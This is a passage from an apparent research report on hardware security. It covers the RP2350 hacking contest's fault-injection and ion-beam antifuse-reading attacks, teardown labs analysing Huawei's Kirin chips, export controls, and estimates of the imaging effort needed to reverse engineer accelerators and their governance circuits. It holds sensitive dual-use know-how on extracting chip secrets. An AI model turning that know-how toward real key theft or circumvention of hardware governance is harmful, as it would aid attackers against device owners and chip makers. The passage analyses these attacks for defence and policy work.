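Few cheap microcontrollers have as much protection against faults as the RP2350. Four detectors on the die halt the chip when they detect a voltage glitch. A small coprocessor helps the boot code check its own results and inserts random delays. Raspberry Pi also published the boot code, which most manufacturers keep secret.

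The contest secret was a 128-bit value in the antifuses, protected by secure boot and a lock on that part of the memory. Entrants could use a test board that gave easy access to the chip's power and clock lines, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Raspberry Pi first offered $10,000 for one month. Nobody claimed it, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December. It received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each, according to its results announcement, *Security through transparency*.

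Raspberry Pi also hired Hextree, the security firm that had helped it set up the contest, to attack the chip outside the competition. The company wanted to be sure of some useful results by January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. Hextree had a head start because Thomas Roth of the firm had tested the chip before launch, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*.

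### Faults on small budgets

Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, attacked the chip as it read its security settings from the antifuses. To detect tampering with its power supply, the chip also reads a known value, called a guard word, and continues only if the value is correct. Cullen worked out from photographs of the die, data sheets and patents that the antifuse memory draws its power through a separate pin. If the power on that pin drops just after a guard read, the memory keeps returning the guard word in place of the real settings. The guard word, when read as settings, switches off the Arm cores and leaves debugging on. The chip then starts its RISC-V cores instead, and the secret is easy to copy.

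Keysight, which sells security test equipment, estimates that the tools for the attack cost well under $1,000. Cullen called it "not a very difficult attack at all" in his talk (*Aedan Cullen Cracks the Raspberry Pi RP2350's Security Subsystem Wide Open*).

One hobbyist had trouble repeating the OTP power glitch attack. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) describes his attempt to isolate the power pin on a board that costs about €8. He unsoldered the chip, tore a contact off the board while cutting a track with a knife, and soldered the chip back on, but it soon stopped working. After a few weeks' break, he ordered two custom boards for about €40. He also had his own current-measuring instrument made and replaced a home-made switching circuit that was too slow. The sums were small and the published attack code was free, but he lost a chip and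 weeks of time. Another hobbyist, Matthias Kesenheimer, has also written about the attack. His voltage-fault tool costs less than $33 to build, according to *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher*.

Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham also used a voltage dip, but against the boot code. The chip has a reboot mode that runs a program at any address the caller chooses, without checking a signature. Only approved firmware already on the chip may request this mode. Muench loaded his own program into memory, sent an ordinary reboot command over USB, and disturbed the supply so that the chip skipped one instruction, entered the special mode and ran his program. The code that receives reboot commands is protected against faults, but the function that carries them out relies on earlier checks of its inputs.

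The glitch detectors should have reacted to the dip. *Security through Transparency* (Roth, Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), co-written by prizewinners, explains that Raspberry Pi had tuned the detectors for the chip's normal 150-megahertz clock, whereas the USB boot code runs from a slower one. Muench left the chip unmodified and used only voltage equipment, for which Raspberry Pi gives no price. He called the work a multi-month project with many dead ends. Keysight has found that errors like the one he exploited are common. In its simulations, 20 lines of code can contain about 20 places where a fault can defeat the program's purpose.

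Kévin Courdesses, another independent researcher, used a laser to disrupt the boot process. The boot code copies firmware into memory and then hashes it for the signature check. A single well-timed fault between the two steps makes the chip hash other data supplied by the attacker. If that data is a genuine signed program, the check passes and the chip starts the unsigned firmware in memory.

Courdesses built the laser system himself for less than €1,000, by Keysight's estimate, and published the manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025). Commercial laser stations cost from about $10,000 to $150,000, according to Tom's Hardware. He had to grind away part of the package to expose the back of the die. The laser disturbed too small an area to set off the chip's detectors, which is unsurprising because there are only four, as IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico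 2 FI Countermeasures* points out.

Hextree mainly used electromagnetic pulses, which didn't require modifying the chip. At their highest sensitivity, the chip's glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough that an attack was still feasible. They measure only at fixed points on the die, so a local pulse could avoid them. Hextree then found two instructions in the code that locks the antifuse memory before the chip accepts commands over USB. Disturbing both left part of the memory unlocked, so Hextree could copy out the secret with Raspberry Pi's own software tool. Although the attack needs two faults in one run, Raspberry Pi described it as reasonably reliable. The chip's random delays gave less protection than intended because Hextree could measure them from outside.

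Neither company has published what this work cost. Hobbyists can buy an electromagnetic injector, the PicoEMP, for $133, according to CNX Software's *PicoEMP* (2025), but there is no evidence that Hextree used one.

### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

IOActive's team read the antifuses directly, which did not require the chip to run. Many engineers regard antifuses as one of the safest places to store a key, and Synopsys, which designed the memory block in the RP2350, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

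Each memory cell is a single transistor with a very thin layer of insulator under part of its gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on. Programming the cell applies enough voltage to break through that layer permanently. The break connects the gate, and the wire that drives it (the word line), to one end of the transistor. When the chip reads a programmed cell, current flows from the word line through the break and the transistor into a second wire, the bit line. No current flows in an unprogrammed cell, because the insulator is intact.

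The team made this difference visible with passive voltage contrast, which failure-analysis laboratories have long used to find faults in chips. A focused ion beam can produce images as well as cut wires, because it knocks electrons out of the surface and a detector collects them. The beam also leaves positive charge on the surface. A spot looks bright if this charge can drain away, but dark if the charge is trapped, because it pulls the electrons back before they reach the detector.

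To use this on the antifuses, the team removed the package and stripped the wiring down to the contacts, the small plugs that connect the transistors to the first metal layer. Only the antifuse memory, about 1.4 per cent of the die, had to stay intact.

The beam then scans the contacts at a very low current and charges the word lines, which partly turns on the transistors. At a programmed cell, the charge on the contact escapes through the transistor and the broken insulator, so the contact looks bright, while the contact of an unprogrammed cell keeps its charge and looks dark. Zonenberg and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern and offer this explanation as a working hypothesis. An ordinary electron microscope does not show the data, because its beam charges the word lines negatively and keeps the transistors switched off.

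The limitation is that two neighbouring cells share each contact. Each cell has its own word line, but the beam charges both lines, so charge can escape through either cell. For two cells holding the bits a and b, the image shows only

a OR b

which is dark if both bits are zero and bright otherwise.

If the neighbouring cells are blank, the image shows the key itself. If they hold unrelated random data, the attacker learns much less. On average, one contact in four is dark, which proves that the key bit is zero. Behind each bright contact, the key bit is a one with a probability of two in three. For a 128-bit key, the remaining uncertainty is about

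96 × (−⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔) ≈ 88 bits

ignoring the error-correction bits stored alongside. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest that an attacker could search through the remaining possibilities, but 88 bits is too many for all but the largest organisations. Their method therefore works best on keys that have blank cells next to them.

The team tested it on chips programmed with known patterns, including a drawing of a cat's face, and the images matched them. Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" that an attacker can extract the data, and paid the full prize. Zonenberg and colleagues expect that grounding one word line would let them read each cell of a pair separately, but they had not tried it when they published.

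An active shield would make little difference, because the chip has no power and the attacker has removed the shield before the reading starts.

### What the ion beam costs

An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker can rent one at a university for about $200 an hour. In January 2025 the University of Washington charged $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for a member of staff. Zonenberg and colleagues say that renting one with a trained operator usually costs two to three times the machine rate, and Keysight gives a similar range of $400 to $600 an hour. These rates have hardly changed since Tarnovsky quoted $350 an hour in 2010.

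Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target chip. Reading the entire memory could take another day. Keysight expects several days per chip. If the machine ran for eight hours on every working day, the rental would cost:

| | Machine only, $200 an hour | With operator, $400 to $600 an hour |
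|---|---|---|
| Development, 1 to 2 weeks | $8,000 to $16,000 | $16,000 to $48,000 |
| Each target chip, 1 to 2 days | $1,600 to $3,200 | $3,200 to $9,600 |

These sums probably overstate the cost of using the machine, because some of the time goes on preparing samples. But they leave out the attacker's labour and the equipment for stripping the chip, a larger omission for anyone without a laboratory.

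As with pay-television cards, the value of the attack depends on how many devices share the key. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) reports little extra risk for products in which each device has its own key, and substantial risk where all devices share one.

### Hiding a key from the ion beam

IOActive suggests a precaution it calls chaffing, in which the manufacturer stores the key in one half of each block of memory and an inverted copy, with every one and zero swapped, in the other half. Each pair of cells then contains one programmed and one unprogrammed cell, so every contact looks bright and the key can't be read from the image. The inverted copy has to include the error-correction bits, which would otherwise give away part of the key.

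Chaffing would probably not stop an attacker who also uses the ion beam to cut or ground the word lines of the opposite copy. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing a larger block of chaffed data and computing the key as a hash of the whole block, so that a single wrong bit produces a completely different key. If an attacker misread one bit in a thousand, a 128-bit key would be read correctly 88 per cent of the time, but a 4,096-bit block less than 2 per cent of the time. The attacker could still correct the errors by taking more images, so hashing makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

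Zonenberg and colleagues recommend that chip designers never store long-lived secrets unencrypted in memory cells. If logic elsewhere on the die encrypted the contents, an attacker would have to reverse engineer that logic as well. The researchers believe their method probably works on every product with the same family of Synopsys memory on TSMC's 40-nanometre process. They had not tested it on other manufacturers' antifuses or other process nodes.

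### The entries compared

| Attack | Attacker | Equipment | Time | Preparation | Result | Fixed in later chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip on the antifuse supply | Cullen, independent | Well under $1,000 | Under five months | Isolate one power pin | Secret read | Yes |
| Voltage dip during a reboot | Muench, university | No figure, but relatively cheap | "Multi-month" | None to the chip | Own code runs and reads the secret | Yes |
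| Laser | Courdesses, independent | Under €1,000, home-built | Under five months | Expose the back of the die | Own code runs and reads the secret | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Hextree, hired | No figure | No figure | None to the chip | Secret read | Yes |
| Ion beam | IOActive, security firm | About $200 an hour, rented | 1 to 2 weeks, then 1 to 2 days per chip | Destroys the chip | Pairs of bits read | No |

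The most expensive method recovered the least, but the cheap attacks depended on particular mistakes in the RP2350 that took months to find. The same tools might achieve nothing on a chip without those mistakes. The ion beam exploits the way the memory cell works, so IOActive could estimate in advance how long the next chip would take. An attacker with more money could therefore count on a result, at least where the neighbouring cells were blank.

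The cheap attacks also required more skill than one would expect from their prices. Courdesses had already defeated secure boot on two microcontrollers from another manufacturer, Espressif, and published the work in January 2024. All the attackers could study the boot code, which they would normally have had to extract first.

The RP2350 is a general-purpose microcontroller, not a certified secure element, so the contest is weak evidence of how such a chip would fare against the same people. Attackers who could run their own code on the RP2350 could read the secret, whereas Ledger Donjon could run its own code on the TROPIC01 secure element and still not get the best-protected secrets immediately. The contest also did not test attackers who have a reason to keep their methods secret, because entrants had to give theirs to the manufacturer to be paid.

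### Later revisions and a second contest

Raspberry Pi said that, after seeing the results, it considered its glitch detectors less effective, injecting several faults easier, and laser attacks less expensive than it had before. In July 2025 it released a revision called A4, which fixes the weaknesses behind the four fault attacks. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company changed only some of the wiring layers, which also hold the boot code, and did not change the transistors. It stopped making the original version, A2, and withdrew the remaining stock.

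None of this helps devices that already contain an A2 chip. Raspberry Pi sold more than half a million of its own RP2350 boards in the first year, and other companies built the chip into their products. Owners can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by programming certain antifuses, although blocking Hextree's means giving up firmware updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no such remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attacks.

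The A4 revision does not prevent IOActive's attack. Raspberry Pi instead promised guidance on how to store secrets so that neither the demonstrated attack nor a future one that separates the pairs would reveal them.

Raspberry Pi launched a second $20,000 contest with the A4. Entrants had to recover an encryption key by measuring signals such as power consumption while the chip decrypted firmware. The decryption code splits sensitive values into random parts, much as a t-private circuit does. To make the task easier, the company supplied a version of the code with some fault protection removed and a signal marking when to start measuring.

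Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, and that the company made the contest easier again by removing a defence that randomises the order of memory accesses. In June 2026 the company's list of news posts still showed no winner. However, the rules excluded fault injection and voltage contrast, the methods that had succeeded the first time. The firmware key is still stored in the antifuses, where an attacker with an ion beam could look for it without measuring the decryption.

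## Commercial teardown laboratories and the Huawei chips

A company that wants to know how a rival makes its chips can pay a teardown firm. The best known is TechInsights, a Canadian company with a laboratory in Ottawa. It offers competitor analysis "from the system to the atomic level", a subscription platform with cost estimates, technology roadmaps and circuit schematics, and evidence for patent owners. A patent owner who wants royalties has to show that a rival's product contains what the patent claims. If the claim covers the shape of a transistor, a cross-sectional image of the rival's chip may be the only proof.

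Competitors sell similar work. Yole Group's reports combine teardowns with estimates of manufacturing cost. SemiAnalysis, an American research company, announced its own laboratory in Oregon in June 2026. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the company spent about a year and a half building the laboratory and already earns money from teardowns of advanced data-centre chips. SemiAnalysis concentrates on data-centre hardware, including AI accelerators, and clients can commission their own teardowns.

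Ahmad and Wagner also say that TechInsights had almost no credible competition for decades, invested too little in equipment, and is now being sold by its private-equity owners. They compete with TechInsights, which is a reason for caution about these claims.

Failure-analysis laboratories work on their customers' own samples. A chip maker may send them a part that broke in use, or a prototype that needs one wire changed before the next production run. The customer gets back images, measurements or an altered chip. Some universities also rent out their instruments, and outsiders can use an ion beam for about $200 an hour.

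### Huawei's processors from 2023 on

Teardown firms became politically important because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips. In late 2020, American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had made its best processors. Chinese chip factories also could not buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, so they had to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

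In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose published specifications did not indicate how powerful its processor was. According to TechCentral, TechInsights reported the following Monday that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor, the Kirin 9000s, using a 7-nanometre-generation process that TechInsights calls N+2.

TechInsights says it analysed the phone within 24 hours. Its team measured the die at 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent larger than the last Kirin chip that TSMC had made, and identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. The first results showed a process finer than SMIC's 14-nanometre one but coarser than 5 nanometres. The team then measured the spacing of the transistors' gates, their fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the lowest wires, and concluded that the chip was made on a 7-nanometre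 process. The details took longer and went into separate reports for subscribers.

Huawei's next two processors changed little. Sohail reports in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that TechInsights found the same SMIC process in the Kirin 9010 of 2024. According to Sohail, a closer look at the Kirin 9020 showed that SMIC was still using a 7-nanometre process, although a leak had suggested 6 nanometres, and that the die was 15 per cent larger than its predecessor's.

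The process did change with the Kirin 9030, which Huawei launched in the Mate 80 phones in late November 2025. Observers had guessed that it was 5 nanometres, 6 nanometres or an improved N+2. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a new version, N+3, that was still significantly coarser than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights read similar evidence more generously, describing the process as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

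TechInsights identified the chip's manufacturing process in two weeks but took months to work out how SMIC carried it out. It published a map of the blocks on the die in January 2026 and a study of the chip's structures and materials in March. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the sequence of manufacturing steps and the full set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print each layer.

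The newest of these chips, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale on 12 September 2026. TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* notes that all the published figures come from Huawei and nobody has verified them independently. Huawei says the chip's circuit is split across two layers of silicon, bonded face to face through about 50 million connections. If so, a laboratory will have to grind away one layer before it can photograph the wiring between them.

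### What a process measurement involves

Ahmad and Wagner published the fullest open account of the Kirin 9030. They photographed the die and compared the areas of its blocks with those in a photograph of the Kirin 9020 by Kurnal, an independent die photographer. X-ray tomography, which images a package in three dimensions without opening it, showed the dimensions of the memory dies stacked above the processor. Some versions of the phone contained memory from the Chinese company CXMT, and others contained memory from Samsung.

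The laboratory examined the finest features with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip and can show much smaller details than an SEM. It cut slices along the gates and across them. It then did the same with a cheap MediaTek phone processor that TSMC had made on its N6 process. The table compares N+3 with N6 and with SMIC's previous process.

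| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from gate to gate | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A standard cell is the building block from which designers assemble logic. To calculate density, Ahmad and Wagner use the Bohr metric, which gives a weight of 60 per cent to a simple gate and 40 per cent to a larger storage circuit. On the usual assumptions, the gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate spacings wide, while the storage circuit has 32 transistors and is 19 wide. If g is the distance between gates and h the cell height, then

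density = 0.6 × 4 / (3gh) + 0.4 × 32 / (19gh) ≈ 1.474 / (gh)

This calculation reproduces their figures for N+3 and N6 and gives the N+2 figure in the table. Gate spacing and cell height are therefore enough to calculate transistor density, the most important number in the debate about Chinese chip making. Since N+3 and N6 have the same gate spacing, SMIC's 5 per cent advantage in density comes entirely from its shorter cells.

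A single measurement can also mislead. The finest wires on Intel's newest processors repeat every 36 nanometres, and those on N+3 are closer together. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their title but call it a cherry-picked metric in the text. N+3 is 38 per cent behind Intel's process in density.

The team also warns that its finest measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. One cut accidentally went through the memory next to the graphics processor, and the team mistook the memory for unusual logic in the processor until a chemical analysis showed the error.

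The claim that SMIC works without EUV is an inference, because a slice does not show what kind of light printed a pattern. Ahmad and Wagner say that they can tell only how many times a manufacturer multiplied it. The finest wires on N+3 look like the product of quadruple patterning, in which a factory turns each printed line into four. This takes more steps and leaves more room for error, so a factory with EUV machines would have little reason to do it at this spacing. Together with the export ban, this makes the inference strong.

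### Why a design or a key is harder to recover

A manufacturing process is the same across the whole die, so a small sample can represent the rest. A typical close-up in this study was 562 nanometres wide, or about ten gates side by side. The die measures about 140 square millimetres, which is room for about 16 billion transistors at the calculated density. The laboratory could cut up any copy of the phone's processor, and it did not need to know what the circuits did.

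Recovering a complete netlist requires images of every layer over the whole area of the chip. Reading a key involves a smaller area, but requires a chip that holds that key. The Huawei analyses therefore show that commercial laboratories can image the features of a recent chip, but not that they can recover its complete netlist or read its keys.

Block maps have similar limits. Ahmad and Wagner compared photographs and saw that the graphics processor had grown from four compute units to six and that a shared cache had 50% more memory. They could not see any changes inside the smallest processor cores, although performance tests suggested there were some.

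An attacker can still save time by buying such a report. Karadağ and colleagues describe a cross-section as a common first step in reverse engineering, because it shows each layer's material and thickness, which helps the laboratory choose how to remove the layers. Teardown firms sell this information. An attacker can also use a map of the die to identify regions they can ignore.

### What officials did with the results

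People drew opposite conclusions from the findings on the Mate 60 Pro. Chinese state media celebrated a victory in the technology war. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights said that the chip showed the resilience of China's industry and that he expected even greater restrictions. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that it showed "the export controls are working" because the chip was years behind American ones, as Manners (2024) reports in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*. The measurements cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how far China would have got without the controls.

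They also do not show how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judges from the process's complexity and newness that N+3 will not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because they are much larger and too few would work. Ahmad and Wagner are less dismissive, and consider what would follow if experience with N+3 were used in developing Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

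Teardowns give more direct evidence of who made a part. In October 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, although export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei for four years. TSMC reported the matter to the American government.

### China's action against TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, along with other foreign companies. The listing covers TechInsights and nine subsidiaries, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) connects the decision with the firm's work on Huawei, including Huawei's AI chips and their reliance on foreign parts.

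The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused a group of companies that included TechInsights of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of "egregious statements concerning China", and of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises. It did not say which accusation applied to which company, but the last fits TechInsights best.

Listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that people and organisations in China may not do business with them either, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information. This makes it harder for TechInsights to buy samples or hire help in China, but people can still carry phones out of the country. Two months after the listing, the firm published its first results on the Kirin 9030.

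China soon relaxed other measures under a trade truce with the United States, but not this one. In November 2025 it removed or suspended restrictions on American firms listed that March and April, according to Xinhua. The suspended Chinese export controls listed by Jones Day (2025), a law firm, cover rare earths, batteries and related equipment. Digital Policy Alert, another database, records the October listing as in force. In November 2026 China extended the suspension for companies listed in April 2025, and on 13 November MOFCOM commented on further adjustments to the list, so the status of TechInsights may have changed.

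### Laboratories in China

China has companies of the same kind. Cellixsoft in Beijing analyses circuits for clients and sells circuit-analysis software, and WinTech Nano in Suzhou does failure analysis for the chip industry. Chinese buyers of the Mate 60 Pro were also posting teardown videos within days. Much less public evidence is available in English about how fine a process the Chinese companies can handle. Karadağ and colleagues excluded papers in languages other than English from their survey and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can do.

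### The same tools for inspection and attack

A laboratory can use a scanning electron microscope to check a factory's output, document a patent infringement, show that a sanctioned company has obtained a foreign die, or map a circuit that someone wants to attack. Karadağ and colleagues add the search for counterfeit parts and for malicious circuits that a manufacturer may have inserted. They argue that defenders need public research to assess what attackers can do. They also say the equipment is so expensive that it is used mainly for national security and protecting supply chains.

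This makes the instruments awkward to control. Chip makers everywhere have legitimate uses for them, older machines are sold second-hand, and an attacker can rent time on a machine instead of buying one. The newest machines are easier to control because they are expensive, come from few manufacturers and need trained operators, so a supplier can know who has one.

In September 2024 the United States began to require export licences for scanning electron microscopes designed to photograph large areas of a chip and align the pictures very precisely, and for software that turns such pictures into a layout or netlist. This narrow rule is aimed at the copying of whole designs. It does little to restrict ion-beam tools that can open a hole over one wire, and export rules do not generally stop a laboratory from selling its services to a customer in its own country.

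American law on chip layouts expressly permits copying a layout to analyse it. Legal trouble usually comes from the purpose of the analysis, as it did for Jung Kwak, the satellite-receiver seller trying to defeat copy protection. The limits are less clear for researchers, and Karadağ and colleagues count unresolved legal constraints on sharing data among the main obstacles in the field.

A laboratory can screen its customers, and some requests should look suspicious. Measuring a manufacturing process takes a few slices through any copy of a chip, but an attacker might want the laboratory to expose the wiring over a security block on a chip that has to keep running, or the contacts of a key memory. Chip designers also order circuit edits on their own prototypes, though, so the laboratory would have to ask for proof that the customer designed the chip.

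There is good evidence that outsiders can buy the necessary services, but much weaker evidence that criminals do. Pay-television dealers hired specialists, but Kwak's group looked for a third party instead of taking the card to an established laboratory. Commercial laboratories keep their clients' work confidential, so a successful theft through one of them might never become public. They also depend on chip makers for business and would lose it if they were caught helping someone steal from one, a risk that a state's own laboratory does not face.

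## Reading out a whole chip

Recovering a chip's whole design is a far larger job than measuring a factory's process from a few slices. A survey by Karadağ and colleagues divides the work into five stages: sample preparation, imaging, stitching, recognition of wires and gates, and netlist extraction. Each stage uses the output of the previous one, so a speck of dust on the die can lead to a wrong connection in the netlist.

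### Where errors enter

After cutting up one copy of the chip for a cross-section, the laboratory strips the next copy one layer at a time. It has to reach the same layer across the whole chip, because if the surface slopes, one corner of the picture shows the third wiring layer while the opposite corner shows the fourth. Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance*, thinned an Intel processor from the back with a precision mill, and the remaining silicon varied in thickness from 3 to 6.5 micrometres across the chip. The finest wiring layers of a modern chip are less than a tenth of a micrometre thick, much less than that variation.

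Their remedy relies on estimating how much silicon still covers a buried circuit. Electrons with more energy travel deeper into silicon, so the energy at which the circuit first becomes visible shows how thick the remaining layer is. At one spot on another chip, the method gave about 2 micrometres where a commercial instrument measured 2.2. The team plans to use such estimates to steer an ion beam that removes more silicon where more remains, but a test at one spot is little evidence that this would work across a whole die.

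The best microscope settings for imaging differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip, so an operator has to find them again for each one. Residue from delayering collects electric charge, which spoils the image. Slower scans reduce noise, but imaging accounts for most of the time in reverse engineering, according to *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* (Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that high-quality images took over 30 days in earlier work.

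Software then stitches the pictures together by matching the strips where neighbours overlap. Small errors add up across a large die, so better programs adjust the positions of many pictures at once. The software also has to align each layer with the one below. If it is off by half the wire spacing, vias can appear to land between wires or on the wrong ones. For the finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030, half the spacing is about 16 nanometres.

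Researchers used to recognise gates by comparing each part of the picture with a library of known ones. They now mostly train machine-learning models, which need large numbers of labelled pictures. A model trained on one chip tends to do badly on another, because materials, shapes and imaging conditions differ. Researchers have tried generating artificial training pictures from design files and adapting general image models, including one from Meta, but Karadağ and colleagues still consider recognition across different chips unsolved. They expect people to keep correcting the results by hand. A teardown firm that has photographed hundreds of chips has an advantage, because universities rarely have access to such a collection.

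Researchers usually score these programs by the share of pixels they label correctly, which can hide serious mistakes. Suppose a speck 10 pixels wide and 10 high makes two neighbouring wires look joined. The speck covers only 0.0007 per cent of a 14.5-million-pixel picture, so the score hardly changes, but the netlist now merges two signals into one. A better measure counts only differences that change the circuit, though few researchers have adopted it.

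In the last stage, the software follows wires and vias from gate to gate. Some earlier errors become visible only at this point. For example, if two gate outputs drive the same wire, the software has usually joined two wires by mistake. An analyst can then check that spot in the pictures.

If the picture itself is useless, the laboratory needs another copy of the chip, because the layer is already gone. With invented numbers, suppose that a chip has 13 wiring layers and that the laboratory gets a clean picture of each layer nine times in ten. The chance of getting all 13 from k copies is

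(1 − 0.1ᵏ)¹³

which is 25 per cent for one copy, 88 per cent for two and 99 per cent for three. The calculation assumes that the errors fall in different places on each copy. Dust does, but a program that misreads closely spaced wires will misread them on every copy.

### Four chips checked against their designs

The best public measurement of imaging effort comes from a study of hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit made before or during manufacture. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether a laboratory could find such changes by comparing a finished chip with its design file. They used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, that Moos had designed during his doctoral research.

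The researchers could not alter chips that already existed, so Moos altered the design files. In each file, he swapped ten standard cells for others of the same size. Four swaps put a filler cell in the file where the real chip had a working cell. Filler cells occupy gaps in the layout and do no computing, and a Trojan would be likely to use these gaps. The other six swaps exchanged one working cell for another. The rest of the team then searched for the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office also took part in the research, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

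The team removed the silicon from the back of each die and photographed only the lowest layer, which contains the cells. The software checked for added cells by looking for vias where the design file showed filler, since only working cells have vias. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a model of the type named in the design file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
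| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Software time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
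| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Debris or dust caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. In a Ruhr University Bochum statement, Puschner says a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. He and his colleagues expect better results from a clean room, a microscope built for imaging chips, and improved software.

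The false alarms are rare, but checking them on a large chip would take a long time. At the 28-nanometre rate of 360 in 1.47 million, a chip with five billion cells would produce about 1.2 million false alarms. One person spending a minute on each would need about 20,000 hours, or ten working years.

The team also had an easier task than an attacker would. It photographed one layer instead of all of them, and had a design file showing which cell to expect at every position. The method would miss a Trojan that changed only the wiring. An attacker who buys a chip has no design file and has to work out what each type of cell does before counting how often it appears.

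The researchers published their pictures and software, but only a reduced version of the design files. In the data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, each cell is an outline with an anonymous label. Other groups can therefore test their own detection programs on the chips without seeing the circuits inside the cells.

### How many pictures an accelerator takes

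A rough calculation shows how the effort grows with the size of the die. Rothaug, Klix and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels*, give the figures for a commercial chip made at 128 nanometres. Their pictures were 4,096 by 3,536 pixels, each pixel was 14.65 nanometres wide, and neighbouring pictures overlapped by 10 per cent. The beam spent 3 microseconds on each pixel, or about 43 seconds on each picture. If A is the area of the die, p the width of a pixel and t the time per pixel, the beam time for one layer is

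T = A × t / (0.81 × p²)

The factor 0.81 is the share of each picture that is new, given the overlap in both directions.

Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the time needed to image the same area. An accelerator's wires are so fine that the pixels have to be much smaller than Rothaug's. At 4 nanometres a pixel, a wire 16 nanometres wide is four pixels across, which is about the minimum software would need to tell it reliably from its neighbours. That figure and the die sizes in the table are assumptions.

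| Die | Pixel width | Pictures per layer | Beam time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm², older chip | 14.65 nm | about 2,000 | 24 hours |
| 800 mm² accelerator, coarse upper layer | 14.65 nm | about 318,000 | 160 days |
| 800 mm² accelerator, finest layer | 4 nm | about 4.3 million | 5.9 years |

The times are for one single-beam microscope running without interruption. They exclude the time spent moving the sample, refocusing and retaking bad images. At one byte per pixel, images of the finest layer alone would take up about 62 terabytes.

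The four-chip study suggests that the estimate is realistic. Its microscope time works out at between 12 and 50 hours per square millimetre, compared with the calculated 64 hours for the finest layer of an accelerator. The study's rates are slightly too high because the team also photographed some of the area around the cells. For the 65-nanometre chip, the team took 4,225 pictures at about 20 seconds each.

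Some electron microscopes scan with dozens of beams at once. With 50 beams, or 50 ordinary machines, the finest layer would take about six weeks instead of 5.9 years. A state laboratory or a large company could afford that. The upper layers need fewer pixels because their wires are wider. A layer with wires four times as wide takes a sixteenth of the time.

An attacker can also image only part of the chip. One square millimetre of the finest layer would take 64 hours, which is a few days' work for a laboratory that rents out its microscopes. If a governance feature's circuits fitted into an area that size, the size of the accelerator would hardly matter for imaging, but the attacker would still have to find the circuits and then strip that part of the die cleanly.

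### What researchers have published

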